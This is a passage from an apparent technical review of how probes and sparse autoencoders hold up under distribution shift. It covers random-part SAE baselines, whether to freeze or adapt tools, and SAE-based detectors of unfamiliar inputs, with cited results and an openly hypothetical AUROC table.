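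The probes passed even though the models' activations had changed. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so activations can change in any perpendicular direction without affecting it. The probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between classes that was available in the reasoning models, compared with the 82 to 86% expected if the rotation alone determined the loss. The size of the rotation was also a poor guide to the change in AUROC, so comparing directions cannot replace scoring the probe.

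A pass is even weaker evidence that a method has found the model's own features. The target distribution may share an accidental cue with the source, or a circuit may work on both because it combines two mechanisms. When a dictionary passes, one with random parts might have passed too.

### Random-part baselines

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random SAEs that came close to fully trained ones on several standard scores. A language model's explanations of the latents scored 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and probes on single latents scored 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, the partly random SAEs scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

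Many of the closest matches came from SAEs that were only partly random. Their directions started at random but could move, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. This leaves considerable room for learning, since a direction that starts perpendicular to a useful one can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

SAEs with completely fixed parts did much worse than trained SAEs on some measures. In one comparison, a trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, a version whose parts could change only a little explained 79%, one with a fixed decoder explained 58%, and one with a fixed encoder explained 60%. But they all scored nearly the same on single-latent probing. At one level of sparsity, the fixed-decoder SAE and the trained one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of latents to choose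 from, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present the results as a criticism of the scores researchers use, not of SAEs as such.

This wasn't a shift test. All the SAEs learned from the same web text, and the study did not compare a source with a target. But the same baseline would make a frozen test more informative, as these made-up AUROCs for single-latent probes show:

| | Source | Target, case 1 | Target, case 2 |
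|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Random-part SAE | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

A trained SAE can have the same scores in two different cases. In the first, a nearly random dictionary transfers just as well, so the trained SAE's good target score is little evidence of what training added. In the second, the nearly random dictionary transfers worse, so the trained directions have kept something that its chance matches lost. A fair comparison needs the same training text, the same rule for choosing a latent and the same frozen threshold for both SAEs. Nobody seems to have published this comparison under shift, so it is unclear which case is more typical.

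Artificial data give another reason for caution. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A dictionary could therefore get a good reconstruction score on a target where the same features stay common, even if it had missed most of the features.

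### Is it unrealistic to freeze everything?

One objection to frozen tests is that users can adapt a tool after a shift. Adapting a dictionary can be quick and require no labels, as the half-second decoder realignment showed. If a user would refit the tool, a frozen score doesn't measure the version they would use.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this view. It tests a steering method on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. The method strengthens the SAE latents active on an image, which pushes the image's activation vector further from the average. Steering with an SAE that was trained on three image collections and then frozen lowered accuracy on three of six new datasets. On photographs of aircraft, accuracy fell from 24.9% without steering to 18.6%. Steering with SAEs trained on unlabelled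 images from each new dataset raised accuracy on all six, reaching 27.7% on aircraft.

Running the frozen test first is still worthwhile. Adaptation starts only after somebody notices a shift and collects enough new data, and until then users get the performance that the frozen test measures. Adaptation can also take more resources than these examples suggest. Ravulapalli and colleagues value their frozen probe partly because refitting a detector for every condition of use would take more resources. Refitting a probe also normally requires labels.

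Adaptation can also change what a feature means. Zhang and colleagues treat the concept that a latent represents as the set of inputs that activate it. Retraining the encoder changes that set, so an old label such as "deception" may no longer fit. Refitting only the decoder keeps the set the same but changes what the latent adds to the activations, so a label describing its effect could become wrong. This doesn't matter for the CLIP method, which never uses labels for its latents, but an auditor who relies on a labelled latent would have to check the label again.

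Freezing every component also makes results easier to compare across papers. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier tests of probes that predict whether answers are right and found no two papers that used the same combination of shifted datasets. More than half considered only one kind of shift, and 61% left out strong supervised baselines. If each paper also adapted its tool in its own way, readers could not tell whether a method did better because it was a better method or because it was adapted more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. Fixing every component before the test makes claims easier to reproduce and to disprove.

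The objection is strongest when a team actually monitors its data and refits on a schedule. Such a team can freeze the adaptation rule instead, by deciding in advance how much target data to use, which settings to try and when to stop. It can then apply the rule to a new target and score the result.

### Can users notice a failure without labels?

Several recent methods use SAEs to detect unfamiliar inputs, mostly in image models. Karmacharya and colleagues run each new image through an ImageNet classifier with frozen SAEs at several layers, and compare the image's SAE latents with the average latents of the predicted class. They treat a low cosine similarity as a sign of shift. Across eight datasets of unfamiliar content, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.924 on one classifier and 0.896 on another. The best of seven existing methods averaged 0.894 and 0.893.

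The averages include easy cases such as handwritten digits, where the AUROCs were 0.986 on the first classifier and 0.998 on the second. On SSB-Hard, whose images are much closer to ImageNet, they were only 0.726 and 0.643. On the first classifier, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept 84% of SSB-Hard images. On the second, using the classifier's highest logit worked better than the SAE, with an AUROC of 0.725.

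Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, looked at how unfamiliar images activate the latents. When a classifier mistook such images for plant pots, the latents typical of plant pots were active, but more weakly and more evenly than on real plant pots. Their detector therefore compares how activation is shared among a class's main latents:

D = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

where Pᵢ is latent i's share on the new image and Qᵢ is its share in the class average. If the class average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a new image has (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), D is 0.23. An identical pattern gives 0. The score ignores overall strength, so an image that activates every latent at half the usual level would also score 0.

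A tool may still work on an unfamiliar input. Chatzoudis and colleagues come closest to testing whether unfamiliarity predicts failure, because they used the SAE's reconstruction error to decide when to switch steering off. They switched it off when the fraction of variance unexplained on an image was above the 99th percentile for unlabelled images from two of the source collections. The table shows accuracy with the frozen SAE on the six new datasets.

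| Images | No steering | Always steer | Steer unless alarm | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Scenes | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0.9% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 23% |
| Everyday objects | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| Satellite images | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

The alarm prevented the large losses on aircraft and scenes by switching steering off almost completely. It did nearly the same on food, where steering had helped slightly, and it lost most of the gain on everyday objects. On satellite images, a stricter cut-off that steered only 54% of them lowered accuracy to 30.4%, below the accuracy from steering them all. High reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning, but a poor way to identify the individual images on which steering does harm.

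As with the swapped cat and dog labels, no alarm of this kind can detect a change in what the label means if the inputs stay the same. The alarm's threshold is also one more component to freeze and test. Such an alarm may be most useful for deciding when to spend money on labels.
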